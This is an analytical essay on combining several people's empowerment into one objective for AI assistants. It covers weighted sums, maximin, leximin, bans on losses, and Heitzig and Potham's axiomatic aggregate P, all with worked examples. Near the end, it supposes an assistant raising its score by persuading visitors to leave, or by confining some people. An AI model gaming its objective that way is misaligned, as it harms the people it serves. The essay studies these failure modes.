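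An objective might give the user a higher weight than the bystander because the user may have bought the assistant or depend on it, and because the assistant probably has more information about what the user can do. But the user isn't always the person who most needs protection. In an example from the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper, a hospital robot's user is a nurse, and the patients are bystanders. A user can also benefit when the assistant gives weight to others. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who says that patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

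Yang and colleagues say that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". Letting the user choose λ doesn't solve this, because a low λ would mostly harm other people. The effect of a fixed λ also depends on how many bystanders there are. Suppose the user has a weight of 1 and each bystander has a weight of 0.1. At home with one bystander, the user has ten times as much weight as the bystander. In a station with 20 bystanders, they have twice as much weight as the user in total, so the assistant may stop being useful to the user. The designer could instead divide a fixed total weight among the bystanders. With a total of 0.1, each of the 20 would have a weight of 0.005, and the assistant could take almost 200 bits of empowerment from one bystander to give the user one bit.

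*Freedom Is All We Need*, whose author is not a professional AI safety researcher, proposes weighting the scores of a whole population by age. An older person's score would count for more than a child's, up to a certain age, so that children matter but the objective includes some of the wisdom of adults. People would report how free they feel by voting, and anyone who didn't vote could receive a score of zero, to stop the AI from discouraging votes. But the AI loses nothing by making someone less free as long as that person doesn't vote.

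The post also proposes that one person's loss should be outweighed only by a larger gain to others. For instance, the assistant could count each lost bit as two. In the example with 99 winners, the loss of 9 bits would then count as 18, so the gain of 9.9 bits would no longer outweigh it. But if 200 people each gained 0.1 bits, their total gain of 20 bits would still outweigh the loss. A fixed multiplier raises the number of people needed to outweigh someone's loss, but a large enough group can always do it.

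Personal weights are also limited because the designer has to assign them to particular people in advance. In the building with three workers, doubling the third person's weight is enough to protect them, because plan C then scores 9.3 and plans A and B score 8 each. But a plan that confines the first person and gives the other two 16 rooms each would score 12 with the same weights, so the assistant would choose it over plan C. Heitzig and Potham instead use an inequality-aversion parameter, which favours gains to people who have less power, whoever they are.

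## Maximizing the minimum, and forbidding any loss

An assistant can also protect people with little empowerment, whoever they are, if it scores each outcome by the least empowered person alone. With E₁, …, Eₙ in bits, it maximizes

min(E₁, …, Eₙ).

In the building with three workers, plan A scores 2 bits and plan C scores 2.3. Plan B scores 0 because it confines one worker to a single room, and would still score 0 even if it opened a million rooms to each of the other two. The result is the same whichever worker plan B confines.

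### The case for the minimum

The best reason to maximize the minimum is that gains to other people, however many, can't make up for leaving one person with a single option. An outcome that does this scores 0, so the assistant rejects it whenever an alternative leaves everyone with more than one. Under a sum, by contrast, 99 gains of 0.1 bits can outweigh one person's fall from 512 options to one.

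Maximizing the minimum also ranks outcomes the same way whether empowerment is measured in bits or option counts. More bits always mean more options, so the same person is worst off on both scales. Giving everyone four lamps adds 4 bits to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The assistant still has to compare one person's level with another's. If Ana has 2 bits, Ben has 3, and the estimator doubles Ana's value by mistake, the assistant will help Ben instead of Ana.

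The rule allows losses to people who are better off. The assistant will reduce one person's empowerment from 9 bits to 3 if this raises the least empowered person's from 2 bits to 2.01.

No published experiment appears to train an assistant on the minimum of several people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested a sum. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent maximizes either its own empowerment or that of one specified agent. Heitzig and Potham ran the gridworld experiment in their 2025 version with one robot and one human. Alamdari and colleagues' doll experiment comes closest because it included a worst-case rule, but it measured expected reward rather than empowerment. The claims below about how maximizing the minimum affects empowerment therefore rest on worked examples.

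Researchers have also tried maximizing the minimum of quantities other than empowerment. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the rule to language models that learn from human preferences, where the usual method fits one reward model to everybody's judgements. In a test with two groups of people who wanted different things, and ten times as much data from one group as from the other, the usual method achieved win rates of 55.11% for the larger group and 45.08% for the smaller. Maximizing the minimum raised these to 57.50% and 60.00%. Both groups gained, so their interests conflicted less than they might have seemed to. The result is therefore little evidence about cases where one person can gain only if another loses.

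### A gate that stays shut

Suppose Ana and Ben are at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one person, with a gate in the middle that the assistant controls. While the gate is shut, each of them has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant opens the gate for Ana, she can reach eight places and has 3 bits, but Ben, who has to wait in a recess until the corridor is clear, has 0 bits. If the assistant opens it for Ben, he has 3 bits and Ana has 0.

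| What the assistant does | Ana | Ben | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps the gate shut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opens it for Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opens it for Ben | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Takes turns (average over time) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

An assistant that maximizes the minimum at each moment never opens the gate, so nobody gets through. One that maximizes the sum opens the gate for one person and has no reason to switch to someone else. If switching meant shutting the gate for even one step, it would have a reason not to switch.

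Conflicts like this are common when people share a space. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* that some situations resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent's empowerment can rise only if another's falls. The corridor isn't quite zero-sum, because opening the gate adds 2 bits for one person and takes 1 from the other, but maximizing the minimum ignores this net gain.

### Taking turns

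The assistant can share the surplus by opening the gate for Ana and Ben in turn. Each then has 3 bits half the time and 0 bits the other half, an average of 1.5. Whether the minimum rule favours taking turns depends on whether the assistant takes the minimum before or after averaging over time. If it takes the minimum at each moment first, taking turns scores 0, because one of them always has 0 bits. If it averages each person's empowerment first, taking turns scores 1.5, more than keeping the gate shut.

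*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) shows that the second order can produce turn-taking, although its experiments use rewards where an assistant would use empowerment. Ten agents play a game called Cleanup, in which they eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent loses a point when it cleans, but everyone benefits. One language model wrote the program that controlled all ten agents, and an AI coding agent repeatedly revised the model's instructions and tools. The coding agent aimed to raise either the total reward or the lowest reward that any of the ten agents accumulated over 1,000 steps.

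Maximizing the total left some agents cleaning all the time. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the programmer, the worst-off agent averaged −211 points. Maximizing the minimum raised that to 290 and lowered the total by only 1%, though the total fell by 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the programmer. All four runs that maximized the minimum produced an explicit way to share the cleaning, while none of the four that maximized the total did. In three of the runs that maximized the minimum, the agents rotated by the clock.

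In one case in the same study, a simpler method that revised only the instructions produced a program under which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. The agents finished almost exactly equal, each losing nearly 300 points. Under the minimum rule, this apparent gridlock is worse than leaving all ten agents idle, which would have scored 0. The search had failed to find a good program. In the successful runs, one program controlled every agent, an advantage that an assistant lacks.

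To take turns, an assistant has to know whose turn it is. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two people have accumulated 10 and 2 points, and the agent can give one more point to either. To maximize the minimum, it should choose the second person, but if the totals were 2 and 10, with everything else the same, it should choose the first. The paper therefore includes the running totals in the state. According to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), such perfect memory makes the number of possible states grow without bound as the run gets longer, so the paper gives older events less weight. The gate requires much less memory, because a clock is enough.

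Whether the result is fair also depends on when it is checked. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness over the long term from fairness at every moment and fairness at regular intervals. Taking turns at the gate passes a check after every second turn but fails one after the first. If a turn lasts a year, the person who waits first spends that year below the average of 1.5 bits.

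Averaging over chance can give the same score to a much worse arrangement. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a training method that runs the current policy many times, averages each agent's total reward across the runs, and adjusts the policy in favour of the agent with the lowest average. If a designer used this method with empowerment in place of reward, the assistant could learn to take turns, or to toss a coin at the start and leave the gate open for the winner for ever. Across many runs, Ana and Ben would each average 1.5 bits, but in every run one of them would never get through. To rule this out, the designer has to find the minimum within each run before averaging across runs.

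Heitzig and Potham describe a version of their objective that computes each person's lifetime power before combining across people, which is the order that turn-taking requires. They prefer to combine across people first, mainly for practical reasons. Even the lifetime version doesn't always favor opening the gate, because it gives extra weight to the moments when a person has little power, by an amount set by a parameter η. With the gate's numbers and no discounting, taking turns beats keeping the gate shut only when η is below 0.69. Above that, the time a person spends waiting with 0 bits counts for more than the time with 3 bits.

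### A person whom nothing can help

Suppose the assistant also counts Cleo, who is under anaesthetic and has 0 bits whatever the assistant does. The minimum is now 0 in every outcome, so the assistant is indifferent between keeping the gate shut, taking turns, and locking Ana and Ben in their rooms, just as it would be if it maximized the product of everyone's bits.

Unlike a product, the minimum can also get stuck above zero. If Cleo has exactly 1 bit and nothing can change it, a product still rises when Ana gains options, but the minimum stays at 1 as long as Ana and Ben each have at least 1 bit. The assistant could therefore take 8 of Ana's 9 bits without lowering its score. The problem becomes more likely as the group grows. If each person has a 1% chance of being beyond help at a given moment, a group of 100 includes at least one such person 63% of the time.

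The usual fix is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives the standard definition, which first compares two outcomes by the lowest value anyone gets in each. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest values, and so on until two values differ. The outcome with the higher value at that point is better.

Suppose one plan gives Cleo, Ana and Ben 0, 2 and 3 bits, and another gives them 0, 9 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0, but leximin ranks the first plan higher because its second-lowest value is 2 rather than 1. It also ranks both plans above locking everyone in. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) notes that several allocations usually tie for the highest minimum. Agents that can't communicate then have trouble settling on the same one, and two assistants in the same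 building could too.

Leximin works well when no action can help the person at the bottom. It does much worse when the assistant can help that person slightly, but only by giving up much larger gains for others. If a day's work would raise Cleo from 0 bits to 0.01, leximin ranks this ahead of freeing 50 people who have 1 bit each. Leximin also depends on exact ties, which estimates rarely produce. An estimator based on random samples might give Cleo 0.002 bits after one action and 0.001 after another, although neither affects her. The assistant would then choose the first action because of noise, whatever it did to Ana and Ben. Rounding the estimates before comparing them would restore most of the ties, but the designer would have to decide how coarsely to round.

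A different repair measures how much of the possible improvement each person receives. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, developed it for statistical predictors that serve several groups. Translated into empowerment, each person's score is

(Eᵢ − Eᵢ⁰) / (Eᵢᵐᵃˣ − Eᵢ⁰),

where Eᵢ⁰ is the person's empowerment under a baseline and Eᵢᵐᵃˣ is the most the assistant could give them if it served nobody else. The assistant maximizes the lowest score. Nothing can improve Cleo's position, so her denominator is zero and she has no score. Han and colleagues assume that every group has something to gain, which means a designer would have to leave Cleo out and protect her from harm by some other rule.

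In their example, a single model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. An existing method, which minimizes the largest shortfall from what each group could have had, achieved 82% of the possible improvement over the baseline for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, leaving them worse off than the baseline. Maximizing the lowest percentage gave both groups 57%. Han and colleagues prove that their rule leaves no group worse off than the baseline. If the baseline is one of the available options, this follows because it scores zero for everyone, so an option with a negative minimum can't be the best.

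This rule also keeps the gate shut when applied to a single moment. With the shut gate as the baseline, each person could gain at most 2 bits, and opening the gate for Ana would give her 100% of her possible gain but Ben −50% of his. Taking turns would give each of them 25%.

### Forbidding any loss

A designer who wants to protect everyone, not just the worst-off person, might allow an action only if it reduces nobody's empowerment. Under this rule, the assistant can't lower one person's empowerment even from 9 bits to 8 to benefit someone else. The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the assistant counts more people.

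Suppose each action has a 5% chance of harming any given person, independently of the others. With one person, the rule allows 95% of actions. With 10 people it allows 60%, and with 100 people it allows 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An assistant with 1,000 possible actions would then have about six left, probably including the ones that do very little. With 1,000 people it would almost certainly have none, except doing nothing if that is the baseline.

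In practice, harms to different people aren't independent, because an action that blocks a corridor affects everyone who uses it. If all 100 people were always harmed together, the rule would still allow 95% of actions. The 0.6% figure therefore illustrates the danger rather than predicting how often an assistant would stall. Measurement error makes the problem worse. In a large group, if the estimate for each unaffected person is slightly too low half the time, the rule will forbid nearly every action, including harmless ones.

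The rule also forbids small losses as strictly as large ones. A robot standing at the edge of someone's reach may reduce their empowerment by only 0.07 bits, but if the baseline is a home without the robot, the rule would keep the robot out of everyone's reach.

### Limiting losses instead

One could relax the ban on losses by allowing small ones, say up to 0.1 bits per person. Whether this limits a person's total loss depends on the baseline. Stepwise inaction judges each action separately, so the assistant can reduce the same person's empowerment by 0.1 bits again and again. If the assistant instead compares the whole run with a fixed reference, the limit applies to the person's total loss.

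The designer could set such a limit by requiring D, Yang and colleagues' measure of disempowerment, to stay below a chosen number for each person. The assistant could then make up for a loss later. Suppose the reference assistant keeps the gate shut. Without discounting, Ana and Ben each get 3 bits in total over two turns, compared with 2 bits under the reference, so neither is worse off over the run, although each has to wait.

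With discounting, the length of the turns matters. If each turn lasts m steps, the person who waits first gains only if γᵐ is greater than one half. When γ = 0.9, turns of six steps benefit both people, but turns of seven steps leave the first to wait worse off than if the gate had stayed shut. A limit of zero would then forbid the longer turns.

A limit can also apply to the group's total, or to another aggregate, which allows some people to lose if others gain. Heitzig and Potham suggest a limit of this kind in an appendix, as a boundary within which an assistant could pursue the goals of its current user. They call an action permissible if

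E[−2^(−L(s′))] ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γᵣ).

P(s) is a single number for everyone's present power, L(s′) is a similar number for everyone's long-term power from the next state onwards, γᵣ is the assistant's discount factor, and E is the expected value. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level forever. The assistant may therefore take any action whose expected future is at least as good as no change.

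Suppose aggregate power is 2 bits, η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, so the right-hand side is −2.5. A renovation cuts aggregate power to 0 for one step and then raises it to 3 bits permanently. Its value is −2.125, so the constraint permits it, although a ban on any loss would not. If the renovation took two steps, its value would be −2.91 and the constraint would forbid it. The constraint protects only the aggregate, so one person can lose power permanently if others gain enough to keep the aggregate up. How much they must gain depends on the formula for P.

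Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints on long-term power, such as a rule that it must never decrease, might be infeasible. This happens when people will lose power whatever the assistant does, for example because a storm is about to close the roads. Even doing nothing then violates the constraint, so the designer has to add a fallback, such as choosing the action that comes closest to satisfying it.

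The permissibility constraint can even lead the assistant into a state where no action is permissible. Suppose it can keep a library open for one extra step, which raises aggregate power from 2 bits to 3, but the library must then close and power returns to 2. Keeping it open is permissible, because the value of doing so is −2.375. But once power is 3 bits, the right-hand side rises to −1.25. Every available action now leads to closing and has a value of −2.5, so none is permissible. A limit based on a reference assistant avoids this problem, because an assistant that does what the reference would have done from the start causes no loss by that measure.

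## An aggregate that limits trade-offs between people

The number P in the permissibility constraint comes from a formula by Heitzig and Potham that lies between the sum and the minimum. It counts every gain but gives less credit for gains to people who already have a lot of power, which limits how much one person's gain can offset another's loss. Heitzig and Potham posted their first version on 31 July 2025 and derived the formula again from axioms in August 2026. Their only experiment had one simulated human, so the claims below about trading one person's power against another's rest on derivations and worked examples.

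### From goals to one person's power

The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Ana is at the beach. For each goal, the assistant computes C, the discounted probability that the person will attain it if they try. C is 1 once the person has attained the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ. A goal that Ana is sure to reach in t steps has C = γᵗ.

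A person's goal-attainment power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is a number greater than 1. In the example of the shared car, Ana can always stay at home and has 5 chances in 8 of reaching each of the other three places. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the sum is 1 + 3 × (5/8)² = 2.17, which gives the 1.12 bits reported earlier.

Raising the exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. Two goals that Ana can each attain half the time count for as much as one she can attain for certain if ζ = 1, but half as much if ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose freely among four rooms has 2 bits of goal-attainment power, while someone carried to one of them at random by a moving platform has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. Unlike empowerment, goal-attainment power can be negative,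 so the person on the platform has less of it than someone locked in a single room, who has 0 bits.

A given delay lowers a person's power by the same number of bits, however much power they had before. If γ = 0.99 and everything Ana might want takes ten steps longer, each C falls by the same factor and she loses 0.29 bits.

The list of goals is a weak point when the assistant compares people. Suppose the modeller lists each of Ana's destinations twice, once with a red coat and once with a blue one, and she can always choose her coat. She now has twice as many goals and 1 bit more power, so she looks better off than Ben, whose destinations aren't split by coat colour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure when it splits some goals much more finely than others. They suggest making every state of the world a possible goal, which avoids the need for a separate list.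 This removes one source of unequal treatment, but the modeller still decides how finely to divide the world into states.

### Combining several people's power

Once each person has a value I, the formula for everyone's present power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now runs over people. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the inequality-aversion parameter and must be positive. Each person adds a charge of 2^(−ξI) to a total, and P rises as the total falls. A person's charge shrinks as they gain power, but it never reaches zero.

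When ξ = 1, the charge is 1 divided by the person's option count, so it is 1 for someone with one option, a half for someone with two, and a thousandth for someone with a thousand. The table applies this to the four plans for the building with three workers, assuming that each worker can reach any of their rooms with certainty and without delay.

| Plan | Option counts | Total charge | P |
|---|---|---:|---:|
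| A | 4, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| B | 16, 16, 1 | 1.13 | −0.17 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| D | 30, 1, 1 | 2.03 | −1.02 |

Plan B has the highest sum of bits, but it ranks third here because the confined worker's charge is larger than the total charge in plan C.

Heitzig and Potham give a rule of thumb for ξ = 1 in a footnote to their 2025 version. If the assistant takes one option from a person who has many, it can compensate by giving two more options to someone who has equally many, or five more to someone who has twice as many. An extra option is worth roughly 1/k² to a person who already has k. If the assistant instead summed people's bits, an extra option would be worth roughly 1/k, so the person with twice as many options would need only a little over two more.

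The formula keeps some practical advantages of a sum. When the assistant compares two actions at any one moment, it can still ignore everyone whom neither action affects. Giving everybody four lamps divides every charge by the same number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. The assistant also still has a reason to help other people when nothing can help one person. Cleo, who is under anaesthetic and has 0 bits, always adds a charge of 1, but P still rises when Ana or Ben gains bits.

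With this formula, the assistant can still favor people who are easy to help, as it would with a sum. It frees the faster of the two people boxed in on a grid whatever the value of ξ, because one person remains at 0 bits either way and the freed person ends up better off if it is the faster one. If the faster person already had 1 bit, an assistant with ξ = 1 would free the slower one.

### The axioms

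The later version derives the formula from conditions on P. It assumes that P depends continuously on people's power and rises whenever anyone's power rises. Six further conditions matter for trade-offs between people:

- **Anonymity.** If Ana and Ben swap power levels, P stays the same.
- **Independence.** If Cleo has the same power in two outcomes, her level makes no difference to which of them ranks higher.
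- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
- **Delay invariance.** If a delay reduces everyone's chances by the same factor, the ranking of outcomes stays the same.
- **Pigou–Dalton.** Moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided that they don't change places. The name comes from two economists who proposed a similar principle for income.
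- **Limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person are so serious that no gain to one other, equally powerful person can make up for them.

Anonymity already excludes personal weights, so an assistant that follows these axioms counts its user and a bystander equally.

The exponential form follows in stages. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that any rule that satisfies independence must apply some function f to each person's power, add up the results and perhaps transform the total. Anonymity makes f the same for everyone.

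Delay invariance then restricts f severely. Since a common delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, a trade that is worth making must remain worth making when everyone has, say, 2 bits less. Most functions fail this test, including a charge of 1/(I + 1) per person. Under that charge, two people with 3 bits each would have a total of 0.50, while people with 2 and 6 bits would have 0.48, so the unequal outcome would be better. If everyone had 2 bits less, the totals would be 1 and 1.2, and the equal outcome would be better. An exponential charge avoids this reversal because taking 2 bits from everyone multiplies all the charges by the same number.

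The only functions that pass are a straight line (which amounts to adding bits), an exponential that grows without limit, and an exponential that levels off. Heitzig and Potham use either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off to exclude the first two. Both fail Pigou–Dalton because moving a bit from a person with more to a person with less leaves the total unchanged under the straight line and lowers it under the growing exponential. They also fail limited trade-off, since a large enough gain to one person can outweigh any loss to another. This leaves the exponential that levels off, f(I) = −2^(−ξI), apart from constants.

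A last condition determines the logarithm outside the sum. When one person makes two unrelated choices, such as 1 bit of choice over lamps and 2 bits over doors, the aggregate should be the total of the two. Heitzig and Potham note that they can't require this for several people. The logarithm changes the units of P but doesn't affect the ranking of guaranteed outcomes at a single moment.

### Which axiom excludes the sum?

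The disempowerment-focus axiom alone rules out adding up people's bits. It requires that if a newcomer joins the group and their power grows without limit, the aggregate approaches the value it had before they joined. A sum of bits grows without limit. An average also violates the axiom, as does any other score that depends only on the group's total bits and its size. As the newcomer's power grows, the total grows without limit whatever the other people's levels are, so those levels can't affect the score's limit.

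The derivation does not need the two fairness axioms, Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off. Of the three functions that remain under delay invariance, only the exponential that levels off approaches a fixed value as a person's power grows, so disempowerment focus is enough to select it, and both fairness axioms then follow.

An axiom about adding a person to the group is enough to produce the aversion to inequality, even without a principle about sharing power, and this affects how persuasive the derivation is. Someone who accepts anonymity, independence and delay invariance can still add bits if they reject all three of disempowerment focus, Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off. Disempowerment focus is plausible if P measures how much power people lack, since someone with unlimited power lacks none. It is less plausible if P measures how well a population is doing, because then adding a very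 powerful person ought to count as an improvement.

### From the sum to the minimum

For a fixed group, the parameter ξ moves the formula from one familiar rule towards another. When ξ is close to zero, each charge is approximately 1 − 0.69ξI, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With n people,

P ≈ −log₂ n + ξ × (average power in bits).

Since n is fixed, P then ranks outcomes by the sum of bits.

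When ξ is large, the largest term dominates the total. If the least powerful person has m bits, the total is at least 2^(−ξm) and at most n times that, so P/ξ lies between m − (log₂ n)/ξ and m. This gap disappears as ξ grows, so the assistant ranks outcomes by the minimum. Everyone's power still affects P, so when outcomes tie on the minimum, the power of the people above it breaks the tie, much as in leximin.

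In the building, plan B has the highest P when ξ is below about 0.26, and plan C has the highest P above that. Plan A overtakes plan B at ξ = 0.5. In the corridor, the gate stays shut at any single moment once ξ exceeds 0.69, so setting ξ = 1 is enough to cause that gridlock.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, and the assistant can take away Ana's only choice to give Ben more. With ξ = 1, their charges before the trade total ½ + ½ = 1. After the trade, Ana's charge alone is 1, and Ben's is above zero however many options he gains, so the total is higher and the assistant refuses. If it maximized the sum of their bits instead, it would make the trade whenever Ben gained more than 1 bit.

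Corollary 4.1 in the 2026 version generalizes this to k other people who have 1 bit each. No gain to them can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

The proof uses the same comparison. The charges before the trade add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 under this condition, and the person who falls to 0 bits has a charge of 1 afterwards.

With ξ = 1, the guarantee therefore holds only when one other person gains. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dana have 1 bit each, for a total charge of 1.5. If Ana falls to 0 bits and Ben and Dana rise to 2 bits each, the total is 1 + ¼ + ¼, which is also 1.5. If Ben and Dana rise even slightly above 2 bits, the total falls below 1.5, so the assistant takes away Ana's last choice.

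As the group grows, the gain each other person needs to offset Ana's loss shrinks quickly. When 99 others start with 1 bit each, gains of 0.015 bits apiece are enough, compared with 0.010 bits under a sum. Against a large group at the same level, ξ = 1 therefore protects Ana barely better than adding bits does.

The protection is stronger when the others start with a lot of power, because the assistant has smaller charges to remove. If they start with 5 bits, each has a charge of 1/32, and no gains to 16 people or fewer can outweigh the loss of Ana's last choice. The protection is weaker when the others start with less power. For example, if Ben starts with 0 bits, the assistant will take Ana's last choice if doing so raises him above 1 bit.

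The table shows how the protection changes with ξ. The second column gives the largest number of people with 1 bit each whose gains can never outweigh the loss of another person's last bit. The third gives the number of people who would have to go from 14 rooms to 15 before the assistant accepted one person's fall from 512 options to one, as in the earlier example.

| ξ | Others who can never outweigh a last bit | Small gains needed to outweigh a fall from 512 options to one |
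|---|---:|---:|
| Close to 0 (sum of bits) | 0 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 106 |
| 1 | 1 | 210 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,521 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 580 billion |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | about 7 × 10³⁷ |

To protect one person's last bit against k others, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1). For eight billion others, the minimum is about 33.

With ξ = 33, an assistant would rarely accept even a small loss to someone with little power in exchange for gains to others. Suppose one person has 1 bit and everyone else on Earth has 2. An action would lower the first person's chance of attaining one of their two goals from 100% to 93%, which reduces their power by 0.1 bits. The assistant would refuse even if the action gave everyone else unlimited power, because it would take about 76 billion people with 2 bits each to outweigh the loss. Small measurement errors would also have large effects. An estimate that is 0.1 bits too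 low multiplies a person's term in the aggregate by almost ten, so the assistant could neglect people in real need to help someone whose power it had underestimated.

No other choice of f would solve this. If a rule adds up a fixed function of each person's power, any finite loss lowers the total by a finite amount, and enough equal gains to other people will exceed it. To protect a person against any number of others, a designer has to drop one of the conditions used in the derivation, as leximin does. Limited trade-off avoids the conflict only because it compares only two people.

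### Is the protection a right?

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, particularly the level of inequality aversion in Corollary 4.1. They believe that minimal individual rights, an idea from social choice theory, can justify this level of aversion. The idea is that every person should keep control over some decisions, even if others would benefit from taking that control away.

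The comparison gives a good reason to reject a plain sum, but the formula provides something weaker than a right. When ξ = 1, Ana's protection lapses if a second person stands to gain, while a right to decide something usually wouldn't. A right also covers particular decisions, such as whom to marry, whereas the formula gives a person's only bit of choice the same protection even if it is a choice between two kinds of tea.

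A person's power can also fall below zero bits, which causes another problem. With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, the person whom a platform carries to one of four rooms at random has −2 bits and a charge of 4. Suppose the assistant can send them to the same room every time, but only by confining three others who can each choose among a thousand rooms. The total charge would fall from 4.003 to 4, so the assistant does it, even though three people lose all their choices and the fourth still has none. If the designer raised ξ to protect people more strongly, the fourth person's charge would grow and the assistant would confine even more people for the same purpose.

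A designer who wants a right could add one separately, for example by forbidding any action that takes someone from at least 1 bit of empowerment to less than 1 bit. The ban would apply no matter how many people the action would benefit, but it would have the same difficulties as any ban on losses.

### What changed after 2025

The 2025 version already contained the exponential function and the recommendation of ξ = 1, but with a looser argument for them. Heitzig and Potham started from the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires some function that gives less weight to gains as a person's power grows. They chose the exponential as a natural candidate because, in terms of option counts, it matches a function that economists commonly use for aversion to income inequality. They set ξ = 1 because this prevents a person's last binary choice from being traded for a gain to one other person.

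The 2026 version replaces that choice of function with the derivation from axioms, expresses the aggregate in bits and leaves the value of ξ open. Corollary 4.1 also makes explicit how the number of beneficiaries matters, whereas the earlier argument considered only one beneficiary. At ξ = 1, both versions rank certain outcomes at a single moment in the same order.

The 2025 version's list of expected behaviours said the assistant would "not disempower humans (by definition)", but the 2026 version's list omits this claim. It could be true only of people taken together, since Ana loses her last choice when two others gain enough. Both versions mention that the assistant may redistribute power between people.

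Heitzig presented the 2025 version in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series about AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Nobody appears to have published a reply to either version. Heitzig and Potham ask for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways the approach could fail.

### When the number of people changes

All the comparisons so far keep the same people in the group. If the group can change, adding anyone lowers P and removing anyone raises it, because each person adds a positive charge, however powerful they are. If a fourth worker who can enter a thousand rooms joins the building under plan C, P falls slightly, from 0.737 to 0.735, although nobody has lost anything.

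When n people have the same power I,

P = ξI − log₂ n.

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by 1 bit. With ξ = 1, everyone's option count would have to double to make up for it.

Removing the least powerful person from the count raises P more than removing anyone else. The table compares freeing the confined worker in plan B with removing that worker, using ξ = 1 for P.

| Rule | Third worker confined | Third worker given 16 rooms | Third worker no longer counted |
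|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of bits | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Average of bits | 2.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Product of bits | 0 | 64 | 16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| P | −0.17 | 2.42 | 3 |

Under P, removing the worker scores higher than giving them 16 rooms, or any other finite number, because the worker would still incur some penalty.

The minimum has a milder form of the same problem. It rises when the single worst-off person leaves, but it doesn't change when someone above the minimum joins or leaves. A newcomer can lower it but never raise it. A sum of bits has the opposite problem. Every newcomer with more than 0 bits raises it, so a thousand people with 0.1 bits each score higher than ten people with 5 bits each. A product of bits rises when a newcomer has more than 1 bit and falls when they have less, if everyone else has more than 0 bits.

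The effect on P comes from the disempowerment-focus axiom. If adding a person with unlimited power makes no difference, and more power is always better, then adding a person with less power must make things worse. The same axiom that is enough to rule out the sum therefore also creates a preference for a smaller population.

Dividing the total charge by the number of people would solve part of the problem. P would become P + log₂ n. For a fixed group, this ranks outcomes in the same order as P, and it rises when a newcomer's charge is below average. Giving the third worker 16 rooms would then score 4, the same as removing them from the count. But this version violates disempowerment focus, and it still rises whenever someone with an above-average charge leaves. If the assistant could give the third worker only 15 rooms, removing them would again score higher.

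Heitzig and Potham write that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large contexts, as they do in welfare theory. They also value P for reasoning about the balance of power between generations, which differ in size. If the next generation is twice as large and each person has as much power as people do today, P falls by 1 bit, which would count as a decline under the permissibility constraint. If the next generation is half as large and ξ = 1, each person could lose almost half their options without lowering P.

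The problem can also arise in a single building. A robot that counts only the people who are present could raise P by persuading visitors to leave, while one that maximizes a sum of bits would have a reason to invite more in. If the robot can't affect who comes and goes, the charges of new arrivals don't give it a reason to prefer fewer people. If it can, the designer can give it a fixed list of people to count. Anyone on the list keeps a charge after leaving or dying, so the robot can't raise P by removing them, as long as it scores them by the power they have left. But if the list is everyone alive today, the people on it will gradually die, and everyone born later will be a bystander.

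## Power over time and under uncertainty, and the behaviour it predicts

P measures people's power at a single moment. An assistant's action affects many later moments, and the assistant often can't be sure which future will follow, so it also has to combine values of P across time and across possible futures, taking their probabilities into account. Heitzig and Potham call the resulting score long-term power, L.

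### Adding up moments

In the formula for P, each person adds a charge that shrinks as their power grows. Moments work in the same way. A moment with aggregate power P adds a charge of 2^(−ηP), and the total for one course of events is

2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP₂) + …,

where P₀ is aggregate power now, P₁ is aggregate power one step later and γᵣ is the assistant's discount factor. The power of the whole course of events, T, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this total.

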